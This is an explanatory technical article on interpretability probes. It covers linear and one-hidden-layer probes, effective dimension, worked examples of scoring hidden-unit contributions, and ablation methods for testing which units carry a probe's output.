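# Effective dimensionality of over-parameterised probes: when a wide hidden layer acts as a low-dimensional network

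## Probes, their hidden layers and a small example

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal state of a larger neural network. The larger network stays fixed, so the probe's accuracy is evidence about what information that internal state contains. Many probes are also neural networks, with a layer of hidden units between input and output. Researchers choose the size of that layer before training, often hundreds of units, but the trained probe may need only a small part of it. The probe's effective dimension is the number of independent input directions that its output depends on in practice. That number can be one or two even when the hidden layer has hundreds of units and the input has thousands of coordinates.

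### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. In a language model, researchers mostly probe the residual stream, which holds a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Every layer adds its result to this vector. Mistral-7B, a fairly small open language model, has 32 layers, and each of its residual stream vectors contains 4,096 numbers. The probe's input x is the vector for one token at one layer.

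Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe. With a single output it computes

f(x) = w·x + b

where w·x multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no question, the answer is yes when f(x) is above zero. The boundary between the two answers is therefore flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. Alain and Bengio trained the weights on labelled examples and blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so that the probe could not change what it measured.

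Alain and Bengio justify using such a weak probe with an argument that starts from information theory. A deeper layer computes its activations from earlier ones, so it cannot contain more information about the label than the raw input did, but it can rearrange that information. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains all the same information, but it doesn't help a person who needs to notice the lion. A linear probe measures how far the network has already arranged the information so that a simple classifier can use it.

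### Why researchers add a hidden layer

A linear probe misses any property that a flat boundary cannot separate. The usual remedy is a probe with one hidden layer:

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Hidden unit i computes wᵢ·x, adds its bias bᵢ, and passes the result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's activation is therefore zero on one side of a flat boundary and grows linearly with distance from the boundary on the other. The probe's output is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight aᵢ, plus the output bias c. The ReLU allows the output to change slope at each unit's boundary. Without it, the output would reduce to (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ)·x plus a constant, which is a linear probe however many units it has.

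Papers call this an MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe, and often describe it as "two-layer", counting the output as a layer. A probe that chooses among several classes has the same hidden units, each with one outgoing weight per class.

The best-known argument for the extra layer comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer language model on transcripts of legal Othello moves and never showed it a board. They then probed its activations to find whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, while probes with a ReLU hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. On a copy of the model with random weights, the hidden layer barely helped, and the error stayed above 25%. So the improvement depended on what the model had learned, not just on the greater power of the probe.

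The follow-up paper *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. A tile's colour depends jointly on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and on whose turn it is. A probe with a hidden layer can combine these two facts in the required way, but a linear probe cannot. Whether a probe needs a hidden layer therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses the labels.

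In language models, adding a hidden layer to a probe often improves it only slightly. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) compared linear probes for places and dates with probes of 256 ReLU units and found minimal improvement. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, adopted that method, again with 256 units, to read numbers in addition problems and found no clear advantage for the larger probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that 128 hidden units raised AUROC by 0.037 on average in probes for the truth of medical statements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

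*More than Correlation* (2023), however, also probed for geographical location and found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones. The error fell steeply with the first additional units, then soon levelled off. The amount of training data may also matter. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probes language models for signs of particular misconceptions. On a dataset of 565 examples, its nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a second dataset, of 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by at most 0.032 in macro-F1 score. The two datasets posed different tasks, so size is only one possible explanation for the difference.

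Sometimes the interesting result is the difference between the two kinds of probe. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) applied both to a forecasting network. On properties such as volatility, the 128-unit probe's performance had already levelled off at the network's first layer, while the linear probe's improved later, after the feed-forward layer. The information was there from the start, and the network then moved it into a form that a linear probe could use, which is the rearrangement Alain and Bengio had in mind.

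*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a wider probe, with 1,024 hidden units and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The paper studies function vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to a language model's activations to make it carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. In ten cases the vector worked even though applying the model's output layer to intermediate activations did not reveal the answer. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. The weaker decoders it was compared with were the output layer and a rescaled version of it. Neither was a trained linear probe, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden layer was needed.

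The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the simplest probe that works. It advises caution when only a nonlinear probe succeeds, because the probe itself may be computing the property. Even a successful linear probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it.

### Over-parameterisation

Hidden-layer widths vary considerably between probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses 50 units as a compromise between simplicity and power. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used 64 units across 25 language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used 1,000 by default. These widths are all round numbers or powers of two, and probes with the larger ones can be criticised as over-parameterised, a term with two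 meanings in this literature.

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) follows the usual definition, in which a network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. Such a network can often memorise its data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts the standard demonstration, in which image classifiers fit random labels almost perfectly, although the same architectures generalise well when the labels are real. Probes are easily over-parameterised. Zhu and colleagues had about 7,200 training examples. On Mistral-7B, a probe with 256 units has over a million weights, roughly 145 per example, whereas a linear probe has 4,097.

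Hewitt and Liang use "over-parameterised" more loosely, for a probe with more hidden units than its task requires. They trained probes to tag parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and reached 97.3% accuracy with 1,000 hidden units and 97.2% with 10. They concluded that the customary widths of hundreds or a thousand units are over-parameterised. The 1,000-unit probe is a borderline case by the usual definition, with about 1.07 million weights for some 950,000 labelled words, but it is a hundred times as wide as the task requires. This excess width is what makes a low effective dimension likely.

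Hewitt and Liang trained the 10-unit probe separately, so they showed that 10 units are enough for the task, but not that the 1,000-unit probe relied on only 10 of its own. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, came closer to showing that a wide probe relies on few units. They started with a tagging probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and used a method that discards units during training. Between 33 and 75 units per layer remained, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary probe's. When they replaced the real tags with random ones, between 137 and 481 remained. Because this method encourages the probe to discard units, an ordinary probe of the same width might use many more, and finding out requires examining that probe after training.

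### Three different counts

"How big is this probe?" has at least three answers.

The width is the number of hidden units the probe was built with. The designer chooses it before training, so it doesn't describe the result of training.

The number of carrying units is the smallest number of units that can preserve the probe's output, within a stated tolerance, when all the others are ablated. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a fixed or sampled value.

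The effective dimension is the number of input directions, where a unit's input direction is its weight vector w scaled to length one. Opposite directions, u and -u, count once because they lie on the same axis. Statisticians formalise this count with multi-index models, which the *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) defines as functions of many coordinates with the form f(x) = g(Lx), where L is a matrix of rank r. The function g can be arbitrarily complicated, but it takes in only r independent combinations of the inputs. When r is 1, the output depends only on position along a single axis.

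Within the chosen tolerance, the number of independent input directions is at most the number of carrying units, which is at most the width. These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a hundred units all have weight vectors along the direction u but different biases. Each unit bends the output at a different point along u, so together they can produce a jagged curve with a hundred corners. All hundred may be carrying units, yet the effective dimension is one. In contrast, ten carrying units with ten independent weight vectors can give an effective dimension of ten.

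Two other quantities have names similar to effective dimensionality but are defined differently. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study the "effective width" of a network with the same kind of units. This is the number of distinct directions among the units' vectors, where each vector combines a unit's weights and bias, so the hundred units above would have an effective width of a hundred. Li and Subramani's "linear effective dimensionality" is the share of principal components that accounts for most of the variance in a probe's input activations. Those activations can vary along a thousand directions even when the probe's output depends on only one.

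### An eight-unit example

A probe small enough to check by hand can show all of this. Its input is x = s·u + t·v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The coordinate s takes the values -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, the coordinate t takes the values -1 and 1, and all ten combinations are equally likely. The label is positive when |s| is at most 1, regardless of t, so six points are positive and four are negative.

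The positive points sit in the middle, with negative points on both sides. The LessWrong post *bluedot technical ai safety puzzle submission* describes a real network with this layout, in which sentences about countries lie near the centre of the activation space and other sentences lie farther out.

No linear probe can classify all ten points correctly. For any linear f with t held fixed, the value at s = 0 is the average of the values at s = -2 and s = 2, because s = 0 lies halfway between them. Both ends are negative examples, so a correct probe needs f below zero at each of them. But then f is also below zero at s = 0, which misclassifies a positive example. A linear probe can classify at most eight of the ten points correctly, for instance by cutting between s = 1 and s = 2 and misclassifying the points at s = -2.

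The nonlinear probe has output bias c = 1 and these eight hidden units:

| Unit | Weights w | Bias b | Outgoing weight a | Term in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0 | -1 | -ReLU(s) |
| 2 | 2u | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5·ReLU(2s) |
| 3 | -u | 0 | -2 | -2·ReLU(-s) |
| 4 | v | 0 | 3 | 3·ReLU(t) |
| 5 | v | 0 | -3 | -3·ReLU(t) |
| 6 | v | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1·ReLU(t) |
| 7 | u | -5 | 4 | 4·ReLU(s - 5) |
| 8 | zero vector | 1 | 2 | 2·ReLU(1) |

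The weights are hand-picked to make each pattern exact, whereas most of the patterns would be only approximate in a trained probe. The probe is also over-parameterised in the usual sense, with 33 parameters for ten distinct inputs.

The sum simplifies in a few steps. Units 1 and 2 have different weights but compute the same term, because doubling w doubles the activation and halving a undoes it. Together they give -2·ReLU(s). Unit 3 supplies the mirror image, -2·ReLU(-s). For any number s, ReLU(s) + ReLU(-s) = |s|, so the first three units add up to -2|s|. Units 4 and 5 cancel on every input. Unit 7 would switch on only if s exceeded 5, which never happens here. Unit 8 has no incoming weights, so its activation is always 1 and it adds a constant 2, which joins the output bias to make 3. Unit 6 is left over, and the total is

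f(x) = 3 - 2|s| + 0.1·ReLU(t)

The last term is 0.1 when t = 1 and zero when t = -1. The output is therefore 3 or 3.1 at s = 0, 1 or 1.1 at s = -1 and s = 1, and -1 or -0.9 at s = -2 and s = 2. It is above zero for all six positive examples and below zero for all four negative ones.

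## Measuring how much each hidden unit contributes

The eight-unit probe is small enough to simplify with algebra. A trained probe with 256 units and untidy weights is not, so researchers have to measure what each unit does. The natural quantity to measure is the unit's contribution, which is the number it adds to the output on a given input:

cᵢ(x) = aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The probe's output is the sum of the contributions and the output bias, so setting one unit's activation to zero while keeping the others fixed lowers the output by exactly cᵢ(x). In a deeper network, a unit's effect also depends on how later layers transform its activation, and researchers usually have to approximate that effect.

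### From contributions to a ranking

The researcher measures each unit's contribution on held-out examples, because an over-parameterised probe may have units that respond to peculiarities of single training examples. Those units would look more important on the training data than they are in general. The researcher runs the held-out examples through the larger network and the probe, records every hidden unit's activation, and multiplies it by the unit's outgoing weight. This gives a table with one row per example and one column per unit. The sum of each row plus the output bias should equal the probe's output, which provides a quick check on the code.

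The next step is to average the absolute values in each column and divide by the total over all units:

mᵢ = average of |cᵢ(x)| over the dataset

pᵢ = mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ

The share pᵢ is the unit's contribution mass. A ReLU activation is never negative, so a unit's nonzero contribution always has the sign of its outgoing weight. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling in the total. The researcher then sorts the units from largest to smallest and plots the cumulative share. The plot is a straight diagonal line if all units contribute equally, but rises steeply and then flattens if a few dominate.

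In the eight-unit probe, the average absolute contributions of units 1 to 8 are 0.6, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5, 0.05, 0 and 2, which total 7.45. Unit 8 contributes the most, with 27% of the total. Adding units 4 and 5 brings the cumulative share to 67%, adding unit 3 brings it to 83%, and adding units 1 and 2 brings it to 99%.

The ranking is calculated correctly, but it is a misleading guide to how the probe classifies. Two thirds of the mass belongs to unit 8, which is constant, and units 4 and 5, which cancel each other. None of these separates the classes. The three units that do have only the remaining third.

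The ranking also depends on the dataset. Unit 7 has no mass because s never exceeds 5 in these ten inputs. On an input with s = 6, it would add 4 to the output. In the original dataset, only unit 3 ever changes the output by 4 or more.

### Why weights and activations alone mislead

It would be quicker to skip the data and rank units by the length of their weight vectors. The trouble is that many different weights give the same function. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z), and so

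(a/λ)·ReLU(λw·x + λb) = a·ReLU(w·x + b)

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weight by λ leaves the probe's output unchanged on every input. Units 1 and 2 differ only by this kind of rescaling. If unit 6's weight vector were changed from v to 1,000v and its outgoing weight from 0.1 to 0.0001, it would have by far the longest weight vector in the probe but would still never add more than 0.1 to the output. The length of a unit's weight vector therefore doesn't measure how much the unit contributes. The size of its outgoing weight doesn't either, because it can be increased by shrinking the incoming weights and bias.

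The product of the outgoing weight's size and the weight vector's length, |a|·‖w‖, does not change under this rescaling. It measures how steeply the unit can change the output once it is on. But it does not include the bias, so it does not reflect how often the unit is on. In the example, the product is largest for unit 7, which never switches on, and zero for unit 8, which has the largest mass. The rescaling rule holds for ReLU but not for GELU, the smoother function in Nadaf's probe. Contributions are defined the same way for both, with GELU replacing ReLU.

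Activations are an incomplete guide too, because a unit can have a large activation but contribute little to the output. Units 4 and 6 have the same incoming weights and bias, so their activations are equal on every input. But their outgoing weights are 3 and 0.1, so unit 4 contributes thirty times as much.

Something similar happens in language models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes "entropy neurons", hidden units that have unusually large weights but very little direct effect on the logits (the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens), because they write along directions that the output layer maps close to zero. They still affect the model's confidence by changing the scale that the final normalisation step applies to all the scores. An ordinary probe has no normalisation after its hidden layer, so a unit with tiny contributions can't affect the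 output in this indirect way. If a researcher adds a normalisation layer there, the contributions no longer add up independently.

Ranking by activation can still help identify activations to discard. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. This raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%. The weak activations therefore matter little even when taken together, but the experiment does not rank the remaining 7.8% by how much each adds to the output.

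### Three scores for a unit

Raw mass, the pᵢ above, is the simplest score. Its main weakness is that it includes constant contributions, so a unit like unit 8 can have a huge mass even though the output bias could replace it.

One remedy is to measure how much a unit's contribution varies around its own average:

spreadᵢ = standard deviation of cᵢ(x) over the dataset

Dividing each unit's spread by the total gives its share, as with raw mass. A constant unit has a spread of zero. A unit's spread is also the root-mean-square change in the output from replacing that unit's activation alone with its average. Spread does not account for the cancellation between units 4 and 5, which both vary a great deal.

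The covariance share takes account of the other units:

shareᵢ = Cov(cᵢ, f) / Var(f)

Here Var(f) is the variance of the probe's output over the dataset, and Cov(cᵢ, f) measures how much the unit's contribution varies with that output. The shares sum to one because f is the sum of the contributions plus a constant, so the covariances add up to Cov(f, f) = Var(f).

The covariance share also measures how much a unit changes the output variance, on average, when units are added to an empty probe in random order. Adding unit i changes the variance by Var(cᵢ) plus twice the sum of its covariances with the units already present. Each other unit is added before unit i in half of all orders, so the average change is Var(cᵢ) plus the sum of its covariances with all other units, which equals Cov(cᵢ, f). The variance that comes from the covariance between two units is therefore split equally between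 them.

The three scores give quite different pictures of the eight-unit probe:

| Unit | Mean absolute contribution | Raw mass | Share of total spread | Covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 8.1% | 12.8% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 8.1% | 12.8% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 16.1% | 25.6% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 20.1% | 24.0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 20.1% | 24.0% | -3.3% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
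| 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |

Only the covariance share picks out units 1, 2 and 3. Units 4 and 5 get small shares of opposite sign because unit 6 leaves a small component of t in the output, which correlates positively with unit 4 and negatively with unit 5.

Covariance shares also have a weakness, which is that they can be negative or exceed 100%. Suppose the probe had two more units, contributing -10·ReLU(s) and 10·ReLU(s). They would cancel on every input, leaving the output unchanged. But each would be strongly correlated with the output, and their covariance shares would be about 250% and -250%. A large negative share is therefore a reason to look for another unit that cancels it. It does not mean the probe would work better without the unit.

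All three scores describe the probe's output, which may be wrong about the label. With labelled data, a researcher can also subtract a unit's average contribution on negative examples from its average on positive ones. In the example, this difference is 2/3 for units 1 and 2, 4/3 for unit 3, and zero for the others.

"Contribution mass" has no standard formula. Anyone who reports it has to state which formula and dataset they used. The literature contains several other scores. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, scores a neuron using both its activation coefficient and the rank of the model's final prediction among the words that the neuron's output promotes.

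A report also has to state its baseline. A unit's contribution is aᵢ·(hᵢ - hᵢ′), where hᵢ is its activation and hᵢ′ is the baseline. Raw mass uses a baseline of zero, and the spread uses the unit's average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) often uses the unit's activation on a second input instead. To study how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, the paper compares activations on "The parents" with those on "The parent". Subtracting removes anything the two inputs have in common, so a constant unit such as unit 8 would score zero on any such comparison.

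For a probe, it makes sense to compute both raw mass and covariance share. Where they agree, the ranking is probably a good guide to which units matter. A unit with a large mass but a small covariance share may be adding a constant, cancelling against other units, or responding to something that barely affects the final output. The way to check any ranking is to ablate units in groups, because removing them one at a time does not show the effect of removing several together.

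### Summarising the ranking in one number

The most direct summary is the number of units needed to reach 90% of the mass, which is five of the eight in the example. The 90% threshold is a convention, and a different one can give a very different count.

The effective number of units avoids the threshold:

N_eff = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

If k units share the mass equally and the rest have none, each of those k units has pᵢ = 1/k and the formula gives k. Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat, and physicists call it the participation ratio. In the example, it gives 5.2 with shares of raw mass and 4.7 with shares of spread. Both numbers are well above three, the number of units that separate the classes, because both calculations include units 4 and 5 at full strength.

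Both summaries are worth reporting, since they can disagree badly. Suppose one unit in a 256-unit probe has half the mass and the other 255 share the rest equally. The effective number is about 4, because squaring makes small shares almost vanish, but it takes 205 units to reach 90% of the mass. A reader who saw only the effective number might conclude that the probe was tiny, when its long tail could still matter.

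Covariance shares can be negative, so they are unsuitable for the N_eff formula, which requires non-negative shares. With the extra cancelling pair described above, the formula would give an effective number of 0.08 units.

These numbers also need a point of comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods, including attribution and probing, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found apparently meaningful activity in a dead salmon.

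The contribution mass in a trained probe can be compared with that in the same probe before training. Some common software draws the initial outgoing weights uniformly from a range centred on zero. If all the units are about equally active, some will have more mass than others by chance, and the effective number will be about three quarters of the width. With 256 units, that is 192, and about 175 units hold 90% of the mass. An effective number of 150 in a trained 256-unit probe would therefore be weak evidence of concentration, while 6 would be strong evidence. Units are not equally active on real data, so it is better to measure an untrained copy than to rely on these figures. Resampling the held-out examples shows how much the result depends on the sample, and retraining from other starting weights shows how much it varies between training runs.

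A report comparing probes of different widths should give the number of units needed as well as the percentage, because the two can move in opposite directions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the larger models were sparser only as a proportion of their neurons. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000.

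The number of neurons needed to reproduce a model's behaviour also depends on how they are scored. Arora and colleagues first ranked neurons with Integrated Gradients, which averages a unit's influence over a series of steps between a baseline and its actual activation. They then switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when computing influence. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly when the other neurons stayed at their average activations. Achieving the same result in the same model took more neurons when they were ranked with Integrated Gradients.

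### Probes with several outputs

In a probe that chooses among several classes, unit i contributes one number per class, aᵢₖ·hᵢ, where aᵢₖ is its outgoing weight for class k. These numbers can be reduced to one score in several reasonable ways.

If the question concerns two particular classes, k and l, unit i contributes (aᵢₖ - aᵢₗ)·hᵢ to the difference between their outputs, and all the formulas above apply to that number. A yes-or-no probe with two outputs should be treated the same way.

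For an overall score, it is important to remove anything that a unit adds equally to every class. Most such probes convert their outputs into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between outputs. A unit with outgoing weights 3, 3 and 3 can have a large raw mass and no effect on the probabilities. The remedy is to subtract the average of each unit's outgoing weights from all of them. The weights 3, 3 and 3 become 0, 0 and 0, while the weights 1, -1 and 0 stay as they are. The output biases need no adjustment, because they don't belong to any unit. The unit's size on one input is then its activation times the length of its adjusted weight list, and averaging over the dataset gives its mass. The corresponding covariance share is

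shareᵢ = Σₖ Cov(cᵢₖ, fₖ) / Σₖ Var(fₖ)

with the adjusted weights used throughout, and it again sums to one over the units. A probe that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each output does not need the subtraction, because there a common shift does change the answers.

In larger networks, storing each hidden unit's contribution to every output takes a lot of memory. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers with 1,000 classes and measured contributions to a single number instead. They mainly used the top logit, the score of the class the network rated highest. Contributions to the top logit leave out units that work by suppressing the runner-up. They also tried the difference between the two highest scores, which includes those units, and found contributions to be about equally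 sparse. Probes are so small that there is little need to choose one number in advance. For 1,000 examples, 256 units and 17 classes, the full table of contributions has about 4.4 million entries.

### Contributions in image networks

The method in that study is called CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. It starts from the same idea as the probe measurements above, but has to deal with many layers between a hidden unit and the output. One of its scores multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes:

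contributionⱼ = hⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ

In a one-hidden-layer probe, the gradient for unit i is its outgoing weight, so this score equals aᵢ·hᵢ. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same score. The methods differ only when the rest of the network is nonlinear. Integrated Gradients then has the advantage that its contributions still add up to the change in the output, and the researchers used it for their main analyses.

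Melander and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on all 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet dataset. The units in this network form channels, each of which looks for one pattern across the whole image, and the researchers summed contributions within each channel. They then measured how unevenly the channels contributed using the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all channels contribute equally and 1 when only one does. The Hoyer index is closely related to the effective number. For n units it equals

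(√n - √N_eff) / (√n - 1)

which gives 0.30 for the eight-unit probe. In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, and became sparser still in deeper layers. Many channels were active on a typical image without doing much for the network's top answer.

Only a few channels contributed much on each image, but different classes relied on different combinations of channels. When the researchers averaged contributions over the images in each class, they needed more principal components to capture 95% of the variation than they did for activations. A probe can likewise use a few units on each input but many across the dataset. In the eight-unit example, the effective number is 5.2 over the whole dataset but 1 on the input s = 0, t = -1, where only unit 8 contributes.

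ReLU activations in ResNet-50 are never negative, even when a strongly active channel lowers the score of the answer, so the sign of a contribution carried information that activations lacked. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of an image tended to have large negative ones elsewhere. In later layers, this correlation weakened, and each channel's contributions tended to be mainly positive or mainly negative. In a single-output probe, the contribution of a ReLU unit can never change sign.

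To test whether contributions identified the right channels, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data as combinations of a few recurring patterns. They used it to find groups of channels that contributed together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely linked to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, it took fewer removals to destroy recognition of a class when channels were selected by contribution than when they were selected by activation.

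The difference was larger in ViT-B, an image transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the units whose activations best matched a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Some of the most active units apparently made the network less likely to predict the class they represented. Removing units selected by contribution harmed the chosen class more than others, although less precisely than in ResNet-50.

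### Judging language-model neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, applied similar reasoning to language models. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on single neurons, partly because a neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap asked what each neuron adds to the model when it fires. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

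A neuron in a language model adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. This vector corresponds to the probe unit's outgoing weight, but it has thousands of coordinates and needs interpretation. The researchers interpreted it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map for reading concepts from intermediate layers. The J-lens comes from averaging gradients over many token positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. The concepts assigned to neurons are therefore less certain than the contributions in a probe, which are plain numbers.

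One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John the Evangelist. It seems to mix two unrelated topics if judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name John. But its only effect on the output is to add "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This figure does not measure how often a neuron adds different concepts on different occasions.

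Outside ReLU probes, a unit's activation can be negative, so its output vector alone may give the wrong sign for its contribution. The John neuron, for example, has a negative activation when it produces this effect, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, selects neurons by what makes them fire and by what they add. These neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. In detecting harmful text, they generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

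The study of factual recall in Part 1 shows a limit of ranking units one by one. The neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts, so their individual contributions could be interpreted. But making the model get the fact wrong usually required changing many neurons at once.

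## Removing units to test which ones carry the output

Ranking hidden units by contribution predicts which ones matter. Ablation tests that prediction by replacing some units' activations and measuring how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value and on which units the researcher ablates together.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero on every input, which shows how the probe would behave if the unit never switched on. In the eight-unit example, unit 8 always adds 2 to the output. Zeroing it leaves 1 - 2|s| + 0.1·ReLU(t), which is negative at s = -1 and s = 1. The probe then misclassifies four positive examples, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

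Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over a dataset. This shows how much worse the probe does when the unit still contributes its average amount but no longer responds to the input. Unit 8 never responds to the input, so replacing its activation with the mean doesn't make the probe worse.

Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with the one it had on another, randomly chosen input. It shows what happens when the unit responds to the wrong input, using only values that the unit takes in practice. Because the result varies from draw to draw, the researcher averages over many draws. When the researcher resamples several units at once, units 4 and 5 still cancel if all the new activations come from the same input, but not if each unit gets its own random input, which makes a harmless ablation look harmful.

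In a probe with one hidden layer, the average squared change in the output from ablating one unit has a simple formula for each method:

zero: Var(cᵢ) + (average of cᵢ)²

mean: Var(cᵢ)

resample: 2·Var(cᵢ)

Zeroing a unit removes its whole contribution, so the average squared change in the output is the average of cᵢ². Mean ablation removes only the variation around the unit's average contribution, so the average squared change is the variance of cᵢ. Resampling replaces the contribution with an independent draw from the same distribution, so the average squared change is twice the variance. Mean ablation always gives the smallest change of the three. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that, more generally, the mean is the best constant for squared error when the output is linear in the replaced component.

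An ablation that changes the output less can still cause more errors. Unit 4 adds 3 when t = 1 and nothing when t = -1. Zeroing it changes the output only when t = 1, where the probe then misclassifies two examples, so accuracy is 80%. Mean ablation makes the unit add 1.5 on every input, so the output is 1.5 too low when t = 1 and 1.5 too high when t = -1. The probe then misclassifies two examples in each half of the data, and accuracy falls to 60%, even though the typical change in output is smaller than with zeroing (1.5 rather than 2.1).

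### Choosing between the methods

In a deeper network, the replacement value can itself do harm, because later layers process it. Li and Janson call this harm spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which is the loss of the information that a component carried about the input. The inserted value may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Zeroing unit 8 can cause only spoofing, since the unit's output is constant and carries no information about the input.

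To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people is receiving something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zeroing. Most of the importance the older methods assigned to these components therefore came from the inserted values.

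Finding the best constant requires training. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the mean, adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps on one part of the data, and keeps the version that does best on another. For a probe, this training is worth doing only if the researcher cares about a measure other than squared change in the output.

Other comparisons don't agree on which method is mildest. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen neurons in three language models and an image model. They added a fourth method, peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common activation. Ablating half of Mistral-7B's attention neurons lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. Resampling lowered it to between 18% and 27%, but the replacement activations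 came from random or machine-generated text, which is harsher than drawing them from ordinary inputs. In the image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero were not statistically significant.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that replacing units with their means did more damage than zeroing them in networks that classify small images. Unit 4 shows one way this can happen. In contrast, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was the more aggressive method and required keeping more components to preserve performance.

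For a probe, mean ablation is the better default because it doesn't count a unit's constant contribution, which the output bias could supply. Zeroing is a useful second test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for activations in general, but it is the off state of a ReLU unit. If a unit is off on most inputs, zero is also its most common activation, so zero ablation is practically the same as peak ablation, which sets the unit to that most common value.

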